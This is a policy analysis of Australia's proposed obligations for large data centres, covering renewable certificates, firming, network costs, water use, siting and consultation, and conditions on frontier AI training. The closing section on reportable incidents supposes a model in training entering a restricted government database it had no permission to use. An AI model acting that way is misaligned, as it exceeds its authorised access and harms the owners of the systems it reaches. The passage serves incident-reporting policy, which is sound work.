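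A data centre owner could get the certificates through a long-term contract or buy them on the market one year at a time. Only the long-term contract gives a bank much reason to lend for a new plant. The AEMC thinks demand for certificates would be enough to get new plants financed, because a similar scheme, the Renewable Energy Target, helped do this. But Parliament set that target years ahead, while demand for the new certificates would depend on how many data centres open and how busy they are.

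The commission also considered making data centres invest directly in power plants. It decided against this after operators said it would slow construction and significantly increase costs, particularly for small centres trying to match their demand exactly. *Powering the digital economy* (2026), by the Clean Energy Council, the renewable energy industry's lobby group, proposes a "Flexible Contracting Framework" that would tie each centre's consumption to investment in new renewables. The aim is to keep households from competing with data centres for existing supply.

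Ministers still have to define "new". The AEMC would count any project that has not yet reached financial close, the point at which its funding is final. Governments also have to decide whether the plant must be in the same state as the data centre. The energy ministers wanted this requirement, while the commission preferred to let owners buy wherever renewable power is cheapest. Under the commission's approach, a Sydney data centre could buy certificates from a Queensland wind farm even when the power lines between the two states were full.

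### The net generator calculation

A data centre that draws 80 MW on average, and might have a 120 MW grid connection, uses 700,800 MWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. To be a net generator, it has to add at least that much energy to the grid.

The amount of new capacity the site needs depends on the plant's capacity factor, which is its average output as a share of its maximum. If the factor is 25% for solar, the site needs 80 ÷ 0.25 = 320 MW of new solar panels. If it is 35% for wind, the site needs about 229 MW of new turbines.

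| Share of consumption to match | Certificates a year | New solar at 25% | Or new wind at 35% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 490,560 | 224 MW | 160 MW |
| 100% | 700,800 | 320 MW | 229 MW |

The table includes 70% because the AEMC used that figure as an example of a simple fixed requirement. It also suggested letting each state choose its own percentage. A centre that covers 70% of its consumption is not a net generator, so the AEMC's example is weaker than Albanese's promise. The two are compatible if the percentage rises. International Business Times reported in October that centres would have to become net producers of clean energy "over time", but gave no dates.

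Other countries have chosen different percentages. According to the AEMC, new data centres above a certain size in Ireland must, within six years, meet 80% of their annual demand with renewable power generated in the country. Germany requires 50% from unsubsidised renewables, rising to 100% from 2027.

Wasted power also increases the capacity needed. The commission cites an estimate that network limits, market conditions and losses along the lines wasted 29% of the wind and solar capacity in regional New South Wales in 2025. If the 320 MW solar farm lost 29% of its output, the owner would need about 451 MW to balance the site's consumption.

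### Why a yearly balance leaves a gap at night

Suppose the site relies on the 320 MW solar farm, and on a typical day the farm produces all its power between 7 am and 5 pm:

- The farm generates 1,920 MWh, exactly what the site uses in 24 hours.
- During those ten hours the site uses 800 MWh, and the other 1,120 MWh goes to other customers.
- During the remaining 14 hours the site draws 1,120 MWh from other plants.

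Over a year, the site generates more electricity than it uses, but its solar farm covers only 42% of its consumption at the time of use. At night, the power comes from whatever else is running, including coal and gas. The midday surplus still helps if it replaces coal or gas elsewhere, but it helps much less on a sunny spring day when the grid already has more solar power than it can use.

Under hourly matching, the owner would have to show that enough renewable power was available in each hour. The surplus at noon would not count towards the shortfall at midnight. The owner could store the 1,120 MWh in batteries, add wind power, move some computing to the daytime, or combine these. This would be considerably more expensive, and covering the last few windless winter nights would probably cost the most.

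The AEMC rejected hourly matching as unnecessarily complex and costly, and thought it would delay the policy. It proposed separate totals for peak and off-peak periods, and possibly for the "shoulder" periods between them. If the peak period ran from 4 pm to 9 pm, for example, the site would use 400 MWh during that period each day and would need certificates for power generated at those times. A solar farm would produce few of these certificates, so the site's owner would have a reason to pay for wind or storage.

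This seems a sensible compromise, but over a year a site could use certificates from windy evenings to cover windless ones, when it would still depend on other plants. The commission has not settled the hours of each period or made a final decision to use periods. Without them, the certificate scheme would require only a yearly balance.

### Would the plant have been built anyway?

If a wind farm would have been built anyway, a data centre that buys its certificates adds demand to the grid without adding supply. Economists call a plant "additional" if it would not exist without the buyer's support.

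The AEMC would not make data centres prove that a new project depended on their money, and the project would count even if it did not. Proving dependence would be difficult anyway, since every developer has a reason to say that its project needed the last contract to go ahead. The commission expects the certificate price to adjust until enough new plants are built. It also thinks many renewable projects are a little short of the revenue they need, so that a small extra payment could get some of them built.

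That argument works if eligible certificates are scarce. They may be plentiful, because the commission would also accept projects already supported by the Capacity Investment Scheme, under which the federal government guarantees new plants a minimum revenue. The scheme's 2025 target was 26 GW of new renewable capacity by 2030, which would generate about 68 TWh a year at an average capacity factor of 30%. If data centre demand triples from about 4 TWh a year, it will grow by only about 8 TWh. If most of the supported projects were eligible, their certificates could be cheap and the duty might cause very little new construction. But some of those projects may never be built without more money, which data centres could provide.

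A stricter definition could exclude plants with a government revenue guarantee, or count only a fraction of their output. This would make the claim of additional supply more credible, but leave data centres fewer projects to choose from in the first years.

Because data centres open faster than power plants, the commission would temporarily let owners use certificates from existing plants, or postpone part of their obligation and surrender more certificates later. Those certificates can eventually balance the megawatt-hours, but they do not compensate customers for the years of tighter supply, since a wind farm that opens in 2032 does not lower electricity prices in 2029. Williamson (2026), in *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later*, reported that this approach could add $40 billion to power bills, and that data centres should bear the cost of higher prices if governments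 allow it.

### Firming

The types of firming the AEMC counts are batteries, pumped hydro, other long-duration storage, open-cycle gas turbines (which can start quickly) and agreements to reduce demand.

Under its proposal, a new data centre would have to show the Australian Energy Regulator in advance that it had enough "firm" contracts to cover its expected load. A contract for whatever a wind farm produces would have a low firmness rating, while a contract with a battery or for a fixed volume would rate higher. A data centre could also buy caps, which compensate the buyer when the wholesale price rises above $300 per megawatt-hour. But it could not rely entirely on exchange-traded caps, because some of the contracts would have to come from new plants, and nobody can trace an exchange-traded cap to a particular plant.

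The 80 MW site shows the difference from the certificate duty. Its solar farm may earn enough certificates to cover a year's consumption, at least under a simple yearly balance, but add almost nothing to its firm supply at 8 pm. A four-hour 80 MW battery, which stores 320 MWh, would cover the evening peak. Covering all 14 hours without sunlight would take three and a half such batteries, plus slightly more solar power to make up for charging losses.

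The regulator would review the contracts every one to three years. A centre whose contracts covered too little of its load would have a chance to fix the problem. If it didn't, it could face a civil penalty and would go on a list of customers to be disconnected early in a power shortage. The government has not yet decided how much of the load the contracts must cover, what share must come from new plants, or whether larger centres should have a higher requirement. States could opt out of this duty.

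### Cutting demand when the grid is short

The July media release promised that large data centres would reduce their electricity use when the grid needs it, and International Business Times described mandatory cuts during periods of peak stress. The AEMC wanted these cuts to be mostly voluntary. It recommended faster connections and lower firming requirements for centres that offer to cut demand, and rejected a general duty to cut it.

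The AEMC's reason was that data centres differ in how much control they have over their electricity use. It said a large cloud or AI company runs its own computers and can sometimes postpone a training job for a few hours. A co-location operator cannot turn off its customers' servers, and a bank or hospital may need its own data centre to run continuously. An AI training site and a bank's payment system could therefore respond very differently to the same order, even if both drew 80 MW.

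The voluntary approach has exceptions. The commission suggested that registered centres might have to obey AEMO's directions in an emergency, and a centre without enough firm contracts could lose power early. In July, AEMO's *Operational integration and visibility of large inverter-based loads* (2026) asked for rules on managing demand in near real time and on giving the operator better information about what large centres are doing. Bowen's October proposal, reported by Hannam, would also be mandatory, forcing centres without firm power to switch off.

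To make a binding rule, the government would need to decide how much a centre must cut its electricity use, for how long and with how much warning. New South Wales has proposed cuts of up to a quarter for two hours. Texas requires new centres of 75 MW or more to accept cuts or use their backup generators when the grid is under stress.

### Paying for the network

At present, a large data centre pays for its own link to the edge of the shared network. It typically does not contribute capital to the upgrades its demand requires deeper in the transmission network, so all customers pay for those through their bills. For example, a centre might build a $30 million connection and also require a $200 million transmission upgrade. MinterEllison quotes Albanese's promise that centres would pay their "full share of connection costs". The effect of that promise depends mainly on how much of the $200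 million the share would include.

Bowen wants data centres to pay for the upgrades they cause. He gave the example of Sydney Ring South, a transmission project that the state will need three years earlier than planned because of data centres. Building it sooner will cost an extra $1 billion in today's money. An existing rule requires some customers on local networks to negotiate in good faith about transmission costs, but it does not apply to data centres. Bowen asked the AEMC to extend the rule to them and to consider a stronger requirement than good faith, including extra payments if an upgrade costs more than forecast. Network companies compete for large customers, so they may not bargain very hard on behalf of households.

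He also asked for financial protection against stranded assets. If a developer reserves 120 MW and then goes bankrupt, other customers could be left paying for a line nobody uses. A deposit or guarantee would shift more of that risk to the developer and discourage speculative applications.

Data centres can reasonably respond that they will pay network charges for many years, and that a larger customer base can spread the existing fixed costs and reduce everyone else's bills. Bowen accepted that this happens but said data centres should still pay for new upgrades. The benefit also disappears if the expected demand does not arrive.

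Dividing the cost will be difficult when several centres need the same upgrade. If five developers in western Sydney need a new line between them, charging the fifth for all of it would be unfair, and so would charging all five equally if one plans to use half the capacity. Bowen split his proposals into two requests and put the more complicated questions in the second. The AEMC (2026) received the second request on 22 July and had not started its formal process by early August.

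### The dispute over renewables and gas

Queensland and the Northern Territory voted against the renewable requirement at the July meeting of energy ministers, according to Mallesons. Before National Cabinet met in August, Queensland premier David Crisafulli said the rules should be technology neutral and that his state had plenty of gas, coal and renewables. "We should choose the energy mix, not a minister in Canberra," he told the state parliament, as Information Age reported. The Northern Territory's chief minister, Lia Finocchiaro, objected to federal attempts to override the Territory's decisions on energy and investment.

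Both governments have a practical interest in the question. The Northern Territory's electricity system is publicly owned, and the Queensland government owns much of the heavy infrastructure in its state. If new demand had to be met only by new renewables, their existing plants would supply less of the growth in electricity use.

On 26 August, Albanese accepted that "all states aren't exactly the same" and said the agreement allowed for this "in a flexible way". Information Age reported that the national rules would not force Queensland or the Territory to mandate renewable energy. SBS News' *Australia wants more data centres* (2026) called this a backdown. However, South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, said the leaders had agreed that renewables would be the main source of power for new data centres. The opposition's energy spokesperson, Dan Tehan, said Albanese had "clearly been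 rolled". Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young said Labor had opened the door to more gas and pollution.

The concession's practical effect is unclear. The day after the meeting, Hannam (2026) reported in *After Anthony Albanese's fold on data centres* that analysts and even state governments were still trying to make sense of it. A data centre in Brisbane might have no renewable duty, or the Commonwealth might impose one on its owner without requiring the Queensland government to do anything. A complete exemption would matter more in Queensland than in the Territory, because Queensland shares a grid with Sydney and Melbourne. A developer could avoid the duty by moving a project to Queensland and still add demand to the same grid.

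The September consultation paper kept the renewable requirement. According to International Business Times, operators would have to underwrite enough new renewable generation to offset their total demand, and could use batteries, pumped hydro or natural gas for firming. Critics called the paper a "massive loophole" the day it came out. Hannam (2026) reported doubts about the government's determination to power data centres with renewables and limit their emissions.

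The AEMC had already counted gas turbines as firming in July, before National Cabinet met, so allowing gas was not a new concession. There is also a good case for some gas. A turbine that runs for 50 hours a year can get the grid through a windless week much more cheaply than a battery that runs out by the second night, and it would produce few emissions in those 50 hours.

"Firming" does not limit how often the turbine runs. If gas supplied the 80 MW site during all 14 hours without sunlight, it would generate about 409,000 MWh a year. At roughly 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, this would emit about 245,000 tonnes a year, and the site would still be a net generator of renewable energy. This is an extreme case, because running a gas turbine every night is expensive. But an AI company may be willing to pay for it if the alternative is a three-year wait for a grid connection.

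The AEMC's time periods would close much of this gap. If the owner had to surrender certificates for renewable power generated at night, a large solar farm would not be enough, however much gas the site had for firming. A limit on the turbine's running hours or emissions would be simpler. If the balance is only yearly, the critics are right to call this a loophole.

Heavy use of gas would also conflict with the federal plan to reserve some Australian gas for domestic customers. Gordon and Runciman (2026), in *The data centre black hole that could swallow Labor’s gas reservation policy*, warned in November that growing demand from data centres could derail the plan. Data centres' turbines could burn gas that the government reserves for households and factories.

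### Industry's objections on cost and backup power

Data centre companies told the AEMC that they understood the goals but preferred incentives to detailed rules, because such rules could make Australia less attractive to investors. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects spending on power plants to become part of a project's initial capital, so lenders will want to know who pays for it. It also thinks demand for long-term power contracts could surge, which would help wind and solar developers but raise costs for data centres and other businesses seeking the same kind of contract.

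The commission replied that the certificates would add little to costs. Data centre investment had continued under the Renewable Energy Target, which works in a similar way, and owners could choose the cheapest new plant or reduce their obligation with their own generation and storage. Existing centres would be exempt, and co-location companies could pass the obligation on to tenants through their contracts. However, the commission had not yet done a full study of costs and benefits.

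A rough calculation supports this for AI companies. At an assumed price of $30 per certificate, the 80 MW site would pay $21 million a year. That would be a few days' revenue if the site earned anything like the US$200 million a month that Walker estimates for a 100 MW centre. The cost would be much more noticeable for a company that only rents out space and power. Both kinds of company would also have to pay for firm contracts and network upgrades.

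By the same arithmetic, the proposed penalty looks weak. An owner who surrendered no certificates would pay $42 million at double the market price, and the owner of a busy AI centre might treat that as an ordinary business expense. The commission said that penalties should prevent this. Such an owner would probably worry more about losing power first in a shortage, which the commission proposed for the firming duty.

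Many data centres aim to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows just over five minutes of downtime a year. Most have batteries for the first moments of a power cut and diesel or gas generators in case it lasts longer. Operators might reasonably expect credit for this equipment, since a centre running on its own generators draws no power from the grid.

Emergency generators may get credit under one duty and not another. The AEMC includes on-site generation in its definition of flexible demand, so starting the generators could count as cutting demand. But the regulator could exclude them from the firming assessment, or give them a lower rating, if they do not take part in the electricity market. State planning conditions may also limit how often they can run. Excluding them or rating them lower seems fair, because a diesel generator allowed to run only in emergencies is not a dependable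 substitute for evening supply. An operator who wanted full credit could install a large battery that trades in the market and also protects the centre during a power cut.

The short version of the AEMC's *Data centre energy obligation* (2026), written for ministers, reports that operators see the speed of approval, construction and connection as the critical factors for investment. The commission therefore offered a simpler connection process to centres that build next to a battery or an existing wind or solar farm, so that they could save time by helping the grid. It admitted that this incentive might be too weak to guarantee new firming.

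### Staying connected during faults

The AEMC's draft technical standards deal with grid disturbances, such as a brief drop in voltage after lightning hits a power line, rather than where a data centre's electricity comes from. A data centre's protection systems may respond to a disturbance by switching immediately to backup power. That keeps the computers running, but demand on the grid suddenly falls, leaving more generation than it needs. If many centres switch together, the imbalance can cause other equipment to disconnect.

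In July 2024, 60 data centres in the US state of Virginia disconnected during a single fault, removing 1,500 MW of demand, according to the AEMC (2026). The AEMC's draft rule of March 2026 would require large data centres to "ride through" certain disturbances, which means staying connected and returning to normal power use within a set time. The threshold for local distribution networks would rise from 5 MW to 30 MW.

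This rule is separate from the renewable and firming duties, so meeting those duties does not ensure compliance with it, and a centre running entirely on coal power could still comply. The duty to cut demand is compatible with the duty to stay connected, because an operator who reduces load by 20 MW at AEMO's request gives the grid time to adjust, whereas a centre that drops 80 MW without warning does not.

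Renew Economy reported that Amazon's cloud business objected to the requirements before the draft came out. A group of data centre operators including Amazon, Google and Meta had forced the Texas grid operator to drop a similar rule. The AEMC argued that aligning its standards with those in use or under consideration in Texas, Ireland and Finland would let companies use the same equipment in Australia. It planned to publish the final rule in late October 2026, months before the AI bill is due in Parliament.

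## Water, location and local communities

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which the owner has to remove to keep the computers from failing. Evaporating water is a cheap way to do this.

### How cooling uses water

In an evaporative system, warm water runs through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. Each litre absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat as it evaporates, so removing 1 kWh takes about 1.5 litres. The tower needs extra water to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind.

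Air cooling uses fans and radiators and almost no water. But on a 40°C day a radiator cannot cool anything below 40°C, so the owner may have to run chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use a lot of electricity. If the air is dry (20% humidity, for example), an evaporative system could cool water to nearly 23°C on the same day with little more than pumps and fans.

A closed-loop system circulates the same water through sealed pipes, sometimes right up to the chips, but the heat still has to leave the building. If the loop ends at a radiator, the site uses very little water. If it ends at a cooling tower, the site may use as much as any other site with evaporative cooling. The Council of Capital City Lord Mayors wants closed-loop cooling to be compulsory, as does Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, in its *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment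 and Communications* (2026). Such a rule would save little water unless it also covered the rooftop equipment that releases the heat.

Hybrid systems cool with air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. They are becoming more common, according to a speaker at a Melbourne industry panel in W.Media's *AI growth puts water and data centre planning to the test*. They are difficult to engineer for AI work, because its power use rises and falls abruptly. They also concentrate water use on the hottest days, when other users need more water too, a problem that Faversham House's *AI boom risks running Britain dry* (2026) describes in Britain. A hybrid site that used 200 million litres a year, all of it on 50 hot days, would need 4 million litres on each of those days. The utility would have to build pipes and treatment plants for that amount, although the site's average over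 the year would be only about 550,000 litres a day.

### Measuring water use

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour that its computing equipment consumes. If that equipment draws a constant 50 MW, it consumes 50,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 438 million kWh a year. At a WUE of 1 litre per kWh, the site uses 438 million litres of water a year, or 438 megalitres (ML).

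The campaign petition *NO DATA CENTRES IN IPSWICH* cites an estimate by Infrastructure Australia, the federal government's infrastructure adviser, that a 100 MW data centre can use 350 million to 2.2 billion litres of water a year, as much as 2,200 to 13,750 households. At that rate of about 160,000 litres per household, the 50 MW site would use as much water as roughly 2,700 households. If the 100 MW is IT load, the estimate implies a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 0.4 to 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending largely on the cooling system.

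The same site's 438 ML is just under 0.1% of Melbourne's water supply, based on Victorian Government figures. The government reports that one Melbourne utility, Greater Western Water, is assessing 19 data centre applications for a total of 19,714 ML a year, or roughly 4% of the city's supply. Data centres now use less than 1% of the drinking water in the Melbourne and Geelong networks, and 13 of the 15 in Greater Western Water's area used only 33 ML between them over the past year. The applications total about 600 times that amount, though some of the projects will never go ahead.

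Hosseini (2026), in *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply*, argued that the viral claims about data centres and water do not hold up, and that what matters is where the centres are, which water they use and how they report it. Reporting is currently the weakest of these three areas. In September, EconoTimes' *Unsustainable* (2026) noted that Australia lacked the data to work out how much energy and water the planned centres would use.

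Saving water can also take more energy than producing it. If the 50 MW site could avoid using its 438 ML of water a year by switching to air cooling, and this raised its average electricity use by 2.5 MW, it would use an extra 21,900 MWh a year, or 50 kWh for every thousand litres saved. A desalination plant needs only about 3 to 4 kWh to produce a thousand litres of fresh water from the sea. In a coastal city, desalination might therefore use much less energy than switching to air cooling, although desalination plants are expensive to build. Inland areas may have no spare water.

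Water use at power stations may also offset some of the saving. Kenny's *Water use in AI and Data Centres* lists electricity generation alongside cooling as a main cause of AI's water use, because many coal and gas plants evaporate water too. The lord mayors want governments to plan water and energy together for this reason.

### What the water duties would require

The July plan included two water duties for data centres, to minimise use and to pay for extra infrastructure. The March Expectations had also included using non-drinking water where possible. PM&C's September consultation paper would require data centres to "use innovative, efficient and sustainable solutions to minimise water use", almost exactly the March wording.

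None of this wording sets a limit in litres, and Mills mentions only "baseline" requirements. The proposal therefore appears to require efficient water use, which is much harder to enforce than a numerical limit.

| Duty | What an inspector could check | Likely dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise water use | The water meter and the computers' electricity meter, which together give the WUE | What WUE the site could have achieved |
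| Stay below a set WUE, if the government adds a limit | The same two meters | Whether recycled water counts |
| Pay for added infrastructure | The utility's costs and its contract with the owner | Whether the utility would have built the works anyway |
| Use recycled water where possible | Separate meters for recycled and drinking water | How much the owner should have to spend on a pipe |

Several groups want firmer standards. Climateworks Centre, a climate research organisation, proposed a mandatory water efficiency standard based on a 6-star rating under NABERS, the national rating system for buildings. Electronic Frontiers Australia asked for legal limits on each data centre's water allocation, a ban on using more than a set amount of drinking water for cooling, and quarterly water accounts. According to the Ipswich petition, Toowoomba's council, in southern Queensland, has voted to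 develop a policy that would stop future data centres from using its drinking water.

A WUE limit would be easy to check, but it would not limit a site's total water use. An owner could halve a site's WUE, make the site four times larger and use twice as much water. A single national limit would also be easier to meet in cool Hobart than in Darwin. A cap on daily use of drinking water would protect the local supply more directly, and the water utility could base it on what its pipes and reservoirs can provide.

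Either approach needs reliable figures. According to Bird & Bird's *Cooling the cloud*, the European Union already requires larger data centres to report their water use every year, and some big technology firms used to treat this information almost as a trade secret. Australia could introduce a similar requirement before setting any limit, and would then have better evidence for choosing one.

The duty to pay for infrastructure would make less difference in some states than in others. Large new water users in Victoria already have to pay the full cost of the works their projects need. Infrastructure NSW's *NSW Data Centre Consultation Paper* proposes the same principle to keep household prices from rising. The Climate Council, an environmental group, suggested that New South Wales review how it recovers water costs, and that utilities negotiate agreements with developers in the meantime.

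Recycled water is practical where a treatment plant is close enough. The Melton plant west of Melbourne will supply Amazon's planned data centre nearby with Class A water, Victoria's highest grade of recycled water. It will be the first such connection in the state, according to Eco News' *Melton plant leads the way with first recycled water connection* (2026). A centre like this usually needs a backup supply for when the plant is out of service. If the backup is drinking water, the rules should limit how often the owner can use it.

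### Where data centres should go

One aim of the location rules is to keep data centres from competing with housing. The two can compete for land near cities and for grid capacity. The lord mayors warned that without a federal framework, data centres would take scarce local network capacity from housing and industry. If each home needs 3 kW at the evening peak, a substation with 60 MW to spare could supply 20,000 new homes or one medium-sized data centre. A useful rule would have to specify who gets that capacity.

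Regional sites avoid some of this competition. The Climate Council wants New South Wales to encourage them "where workloads allow", to relieve the city grid and support regional economies. Training an AI model is a suitable workload, but a bank may want its payment system closer to its customers. The lord mayors added that spreading centres out would make the country less vulnerable to a disaster in one city. But a dry inland town may have less water to spare than Sydney, and fewer empty houses for construction workers.

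The Commonwealth cannot rezone a suburb or a farm, but it could probably use its power over corporations to ban companies from running large data centres within 200 metres of a school. State planners would still choose among the remaining sites. The government wants local communities to have input on locations, according to Build Australia's *New AI standards set to reshape data centre construction* (2026).

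The need for such a rule came up at a Senate inquiry in September. The Point's *Developer’s legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development* reports that residents of Lane Cove West in Sydney objected to a three-storey data centre planned 16 metres from the residential boundary and about 160 metres from a primary school. The inquiry heard that New South Wales had no specific rule against building so close.

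Residents also complained that planners mostly assess each centre separately. The analysis described in Climate Control News' *Report identifies gaps in regulations* (2026) supports this complaint. Australia has about 165 data centres and another 225 proposed, and regulators have few ways to assess the combined effect of several large centres on a shared water supply. Greater Western Water's 19 applicants might together request too much water even if each request is acceptable on its own.

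### Consultation and training

Under the reported tiers, the duties to "engage meaningfully" with communities and councils and to help build skills would apply only to the top size band. An owner with a single 90 MW data centre would have no federal duty to consult anyone, even if the centre were next to a school.

Much depends on what counts as consulting "meaningfully". Residents near Moss Vale, south-west of Sydney, told the Senate inquiry that consultation on a data centre and gas power station had been little more than "a PowerPoint presentation and a few Post-it notes". The state approved the Marsden Park centre in 2025, but a woman who lives less than a kilometre away learned about it in June 2026. In Lane Cove West, residents said the developer, Goodman, had told them that consultation would not really change its plans.

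An inspector can easily check whether a company sent letters and held meetings. The law could also test whether the company listened by requiring it to publish the objections it received, what it changed in response, and why it rejected the rest. Goodman could still refuse to move its building, but it would have to publish its reasons.

Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted compulsory consultation for data centres of 30 MW or more, and a veto for councils that have formally declared a moratorium. A veto would give residents bargaining power, but it would also let one council block a project that the rest of the state needs. Councils already have some influence. InSight+ (2025) reported that one withdrew its support for a data centre at Merrifield, north of Melbourne, after concerns about energy, water and consultation with Traditional Owners.

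The training duty would be easier to measure. The Commonwealth already aims for apprentices, trainees and cadets to work 10% of the hours on its own large construction projects, and it could apply the same target to data centres. But a data centre employs far fewer people once it is built, so a target that covers only construction might leave apprentices without a job halfway through their training.

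### The Western Downs Digital Park

Anthropic's September lease is at the largest data centre yet proposed in Australia, a 725-hectare project near Dalby in Queensland. The developer, Zerra DC, plans four buildings with a total IT capacity of 1.44 GW, and the lease is for the first stage, according to Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*. At full load and a WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, the site would use about 12,600 ML of water a year, nearly two-thirds of what all 19 Melbourne applicants want, though with air cooling it might use very little.

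That uncertainty was one of the main local objections. Liza Balmain, a farmer and spokesperson for Save our Darling Downs, told The Queenslander's *Boom or bust?* (2026) that nobody had explained exactly where the water would come from. She thought five good seasons had made people complacent about drought, and said a larger population would need water too. EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026) lists housing and power as the other concerns. The plan includes a 1,500-unit village for workers, which should take some pressure off local rents.

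*Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval* (Howland, 2026) gives a later count, in which 625 of 627 submissions to the council objected or asked for a delay. People who are content with a project rarely write in, so the count does not measure local opinion, but it shows that the developer had failed to reassure many of those who cared most.

The federal environment regulator cleared the project on 25 November, 58 days after the referral, finding that a significant impact on nationally protected matters was unlikely. The finding did not mean that the district had enough water, since federal environmental law's separate test for effects on water resources applies only to large coal mines and some gas projects.

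The council still had to decide on the development application. Two days later, Queensland's deputy premier, Jarrod Bleijie, ordered the council to wait 60 days while the state examined the project's effects, including on water security, according to The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026). Angela Prenzler of the group Western Downs Says Pause welcomed the delay and said no government had specific legislation to prevent or limit the impacts. A petition against the project had gathered almost 25,000 signatures since August, though some signatories may live outside the district.

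The mayor, Andrew Smith, also supported the pause. In September he had been excited about the prospect of more than 2,000 construction jobs and 1,000 or more permanent ones, but noted that jobs could not be the council's reason for approving a development. By December he wanted to be confident that "the right questions have been asked" before the council decided.

Zerra DC and Anthropic also welcomed the pause. They called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia for AI infrastructure and promised "skilled, long-term careers" close to home. The promise of jobs addresses the concern about who would benefit, but not Balmain's question about water.

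The planned standards would help with some of this. The site is far above 100 MW, so its owner would have to minimise water use, pay for new pipes, consult residents and train local workers. But these duties would not guarantee Dalby any particular amount of water in a drought or let residents refuse the project. The standards may not apply if the bill treats the project as an existing one. Bleijie's 60 days end in late January 2027, shortly before the government hopes to introduce the bill.

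## Conditions on training AI models in Australia

The September consultation paper also proposes conditions for companies that train advanced models in Australia. The duties on power, water and consultation would be the same whatever a data centre is used for. The two sets of rules could apply to different companies on the same site. At the Western Downs Digital Park, for example, the owner of the buildings would have to find new power supply, while a tenant that trained models there would have to meet the training conditions. Anthropic, the first tenant, plans only to run its models there, not train them.

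### Why the government treats training separately

PM&C says investment in AI training offers "a step-change in benefits", including security, safety, skills, research and innovation. It counts both developing AI in Australia and partnering with the companies that build frontier models as parts of "sovereign AI capability". It also thinks Australia could host computing for its region as a trusted member of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

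Foreign companies would have to do most of this training. The National AI Plan did not aim to build an Australian frontier model, which The Strategist considered wise because such a model would cost billions and fall behind within months. If foreign firms did their research in Australia, according to the article, engineers would move there and start new companies. The Strategist also argued that firms with a substantial presence in the country would pay more attention to Australian policy, work more closely with the AI Safety Institute and be more willing to help the intelligence and defence agencies.

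Most of these benefits come from researchers rather than computers. A company could control the training from San Francisco and employ only a maintenance crew in Queensland, so there is good reason to attach conditions.

### The proposed conditions

Apart from support for creators, which is mainly a copyright matter, the conditions have three parts:

| Condition | What the government proposes | Details not reported |
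| --- | --- | --- |
| Security and safety | Minimum expectations for frontier training in Australia | The measures required and who checks them |
| Incidents | Companies tell Australian authorities about "reportable AI incidents" | Which incidents, which authority and how quickly |
| Local investment | Companies invest in local capability, skills, research and innovation | How much, and in what form |

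It is not clear exactly who would have to comply. Mills refers to "frontier AI training operations", and International Business Times to entities that carry out "high-capacity" training within Australia. These descriptions could cover different organisations. For example, a weather agency might use a huge amount of computing to train a forecasting model that would not usually be called a frontier model, while a company could bring a finished frontier model to Sydney and retrain it for a week on a few hundred chips.

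The government could set the threshold as an amount of computation, as the industry department suggested in 2024. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a cluster of 3,000 chips, roughly the scale Charlton gave for Australia's clusters, would take 386 days to reach it. A cluster of 50,000 chips would take 23 days. The conditions would therefore apply to almost nobody in Australia today, and would matter only if the companies Albanese wants to attract arrived. The law would also have to specify whether computation overseas counts, because a company could do 95% of the training in Texas and the rest in Queensland.

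Mills and International Business Times also differ on how strict the security and safety rules would be. Mills writes that companies "could" face minimum expectations, while International Business Times describes binding baselines. A useful minimum would require companies to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It would also require companies to stop a model in training from reaching computers it has no permission to use.

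The investment condition partly revives the fifth of the March 2026 Expectations, on access to computing power. Computing time would be one of the easier contributions to measure. If a company with 50,000 chips reserved 2% of them for Australian researchers, the researchers would have 1,000 chips, a large addition by local standards. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that would be worth about $26 million a year. But the company could offer its oldest chips, or offer chips only when it didn't need them, so the condition would need to specify quality as well as quantity. A general duty to "invest in skills" would be much easier to satisfy, for example with a few scholarships.

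### What counts as a reportable AI incident

In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, Australian technology journalist cmwlsn (2026) was "pleasantly surprised" to find safety arrangements for frontier models in the consultation paper, because experts had been asking for them and the government had barely raised the subject. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the government had until then planned to manage major AI incidents through its existing crisis arrangements. Those arrangements are of little use if only the company knows about an incident.

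Neither Mills nor International Business Times defines a reportable incident. The best guide is a government review of AI-driven cyber incidents that began on 24 September. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on reporting AI-driven cyber incidents, software weaknesses that AI discovers, and AI safety incidents related to cyber security. In November, the review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with a time limit, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A misaligned model pursues something its developer did not intend. An agentic incident involves an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as visiting websites or running programs.

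If a thief copied a model's weights from a training site in Queensland, the theft would not be misaligned behaviour by the model, and it would be an agentic incident only if the thief used an AI agent. The law should explicitly make the theft of weights reportable, because the government would want to know that criminals or a foreign state had an advanced model. It should also specify whether the landlord has to report a theft that its security staff notice before the AI company does. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act already requires some data centre operators to report serious cyber incidents, sometimes within 12 hours. But it covers centres that store or process important data for governments or other critical infrastructure, and a site used only for training might not qualify.

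In the second case, a company asks a model in training to summarise public statistics, and the model enters a restricted government database. This fits both phrases in the recommendation. Setting the threshold for a report is difficult because models in training often depart from their instructions in small ways. If the model had merely opened the wrong folder on its developer's test computer, the incident would not be worth reporting. A sensible threshold might be that the model affected, or seriously tried to affect, someone else's system.

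In the third case, a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The answer could kill the user, but it has little to do with cyber security or where the company trained the model. The digital duty of care and consumer law are better suited to it. An answer that gave someone real help with making a biological weapon would be different, and the phrase "not limited to" leaves room to include it.

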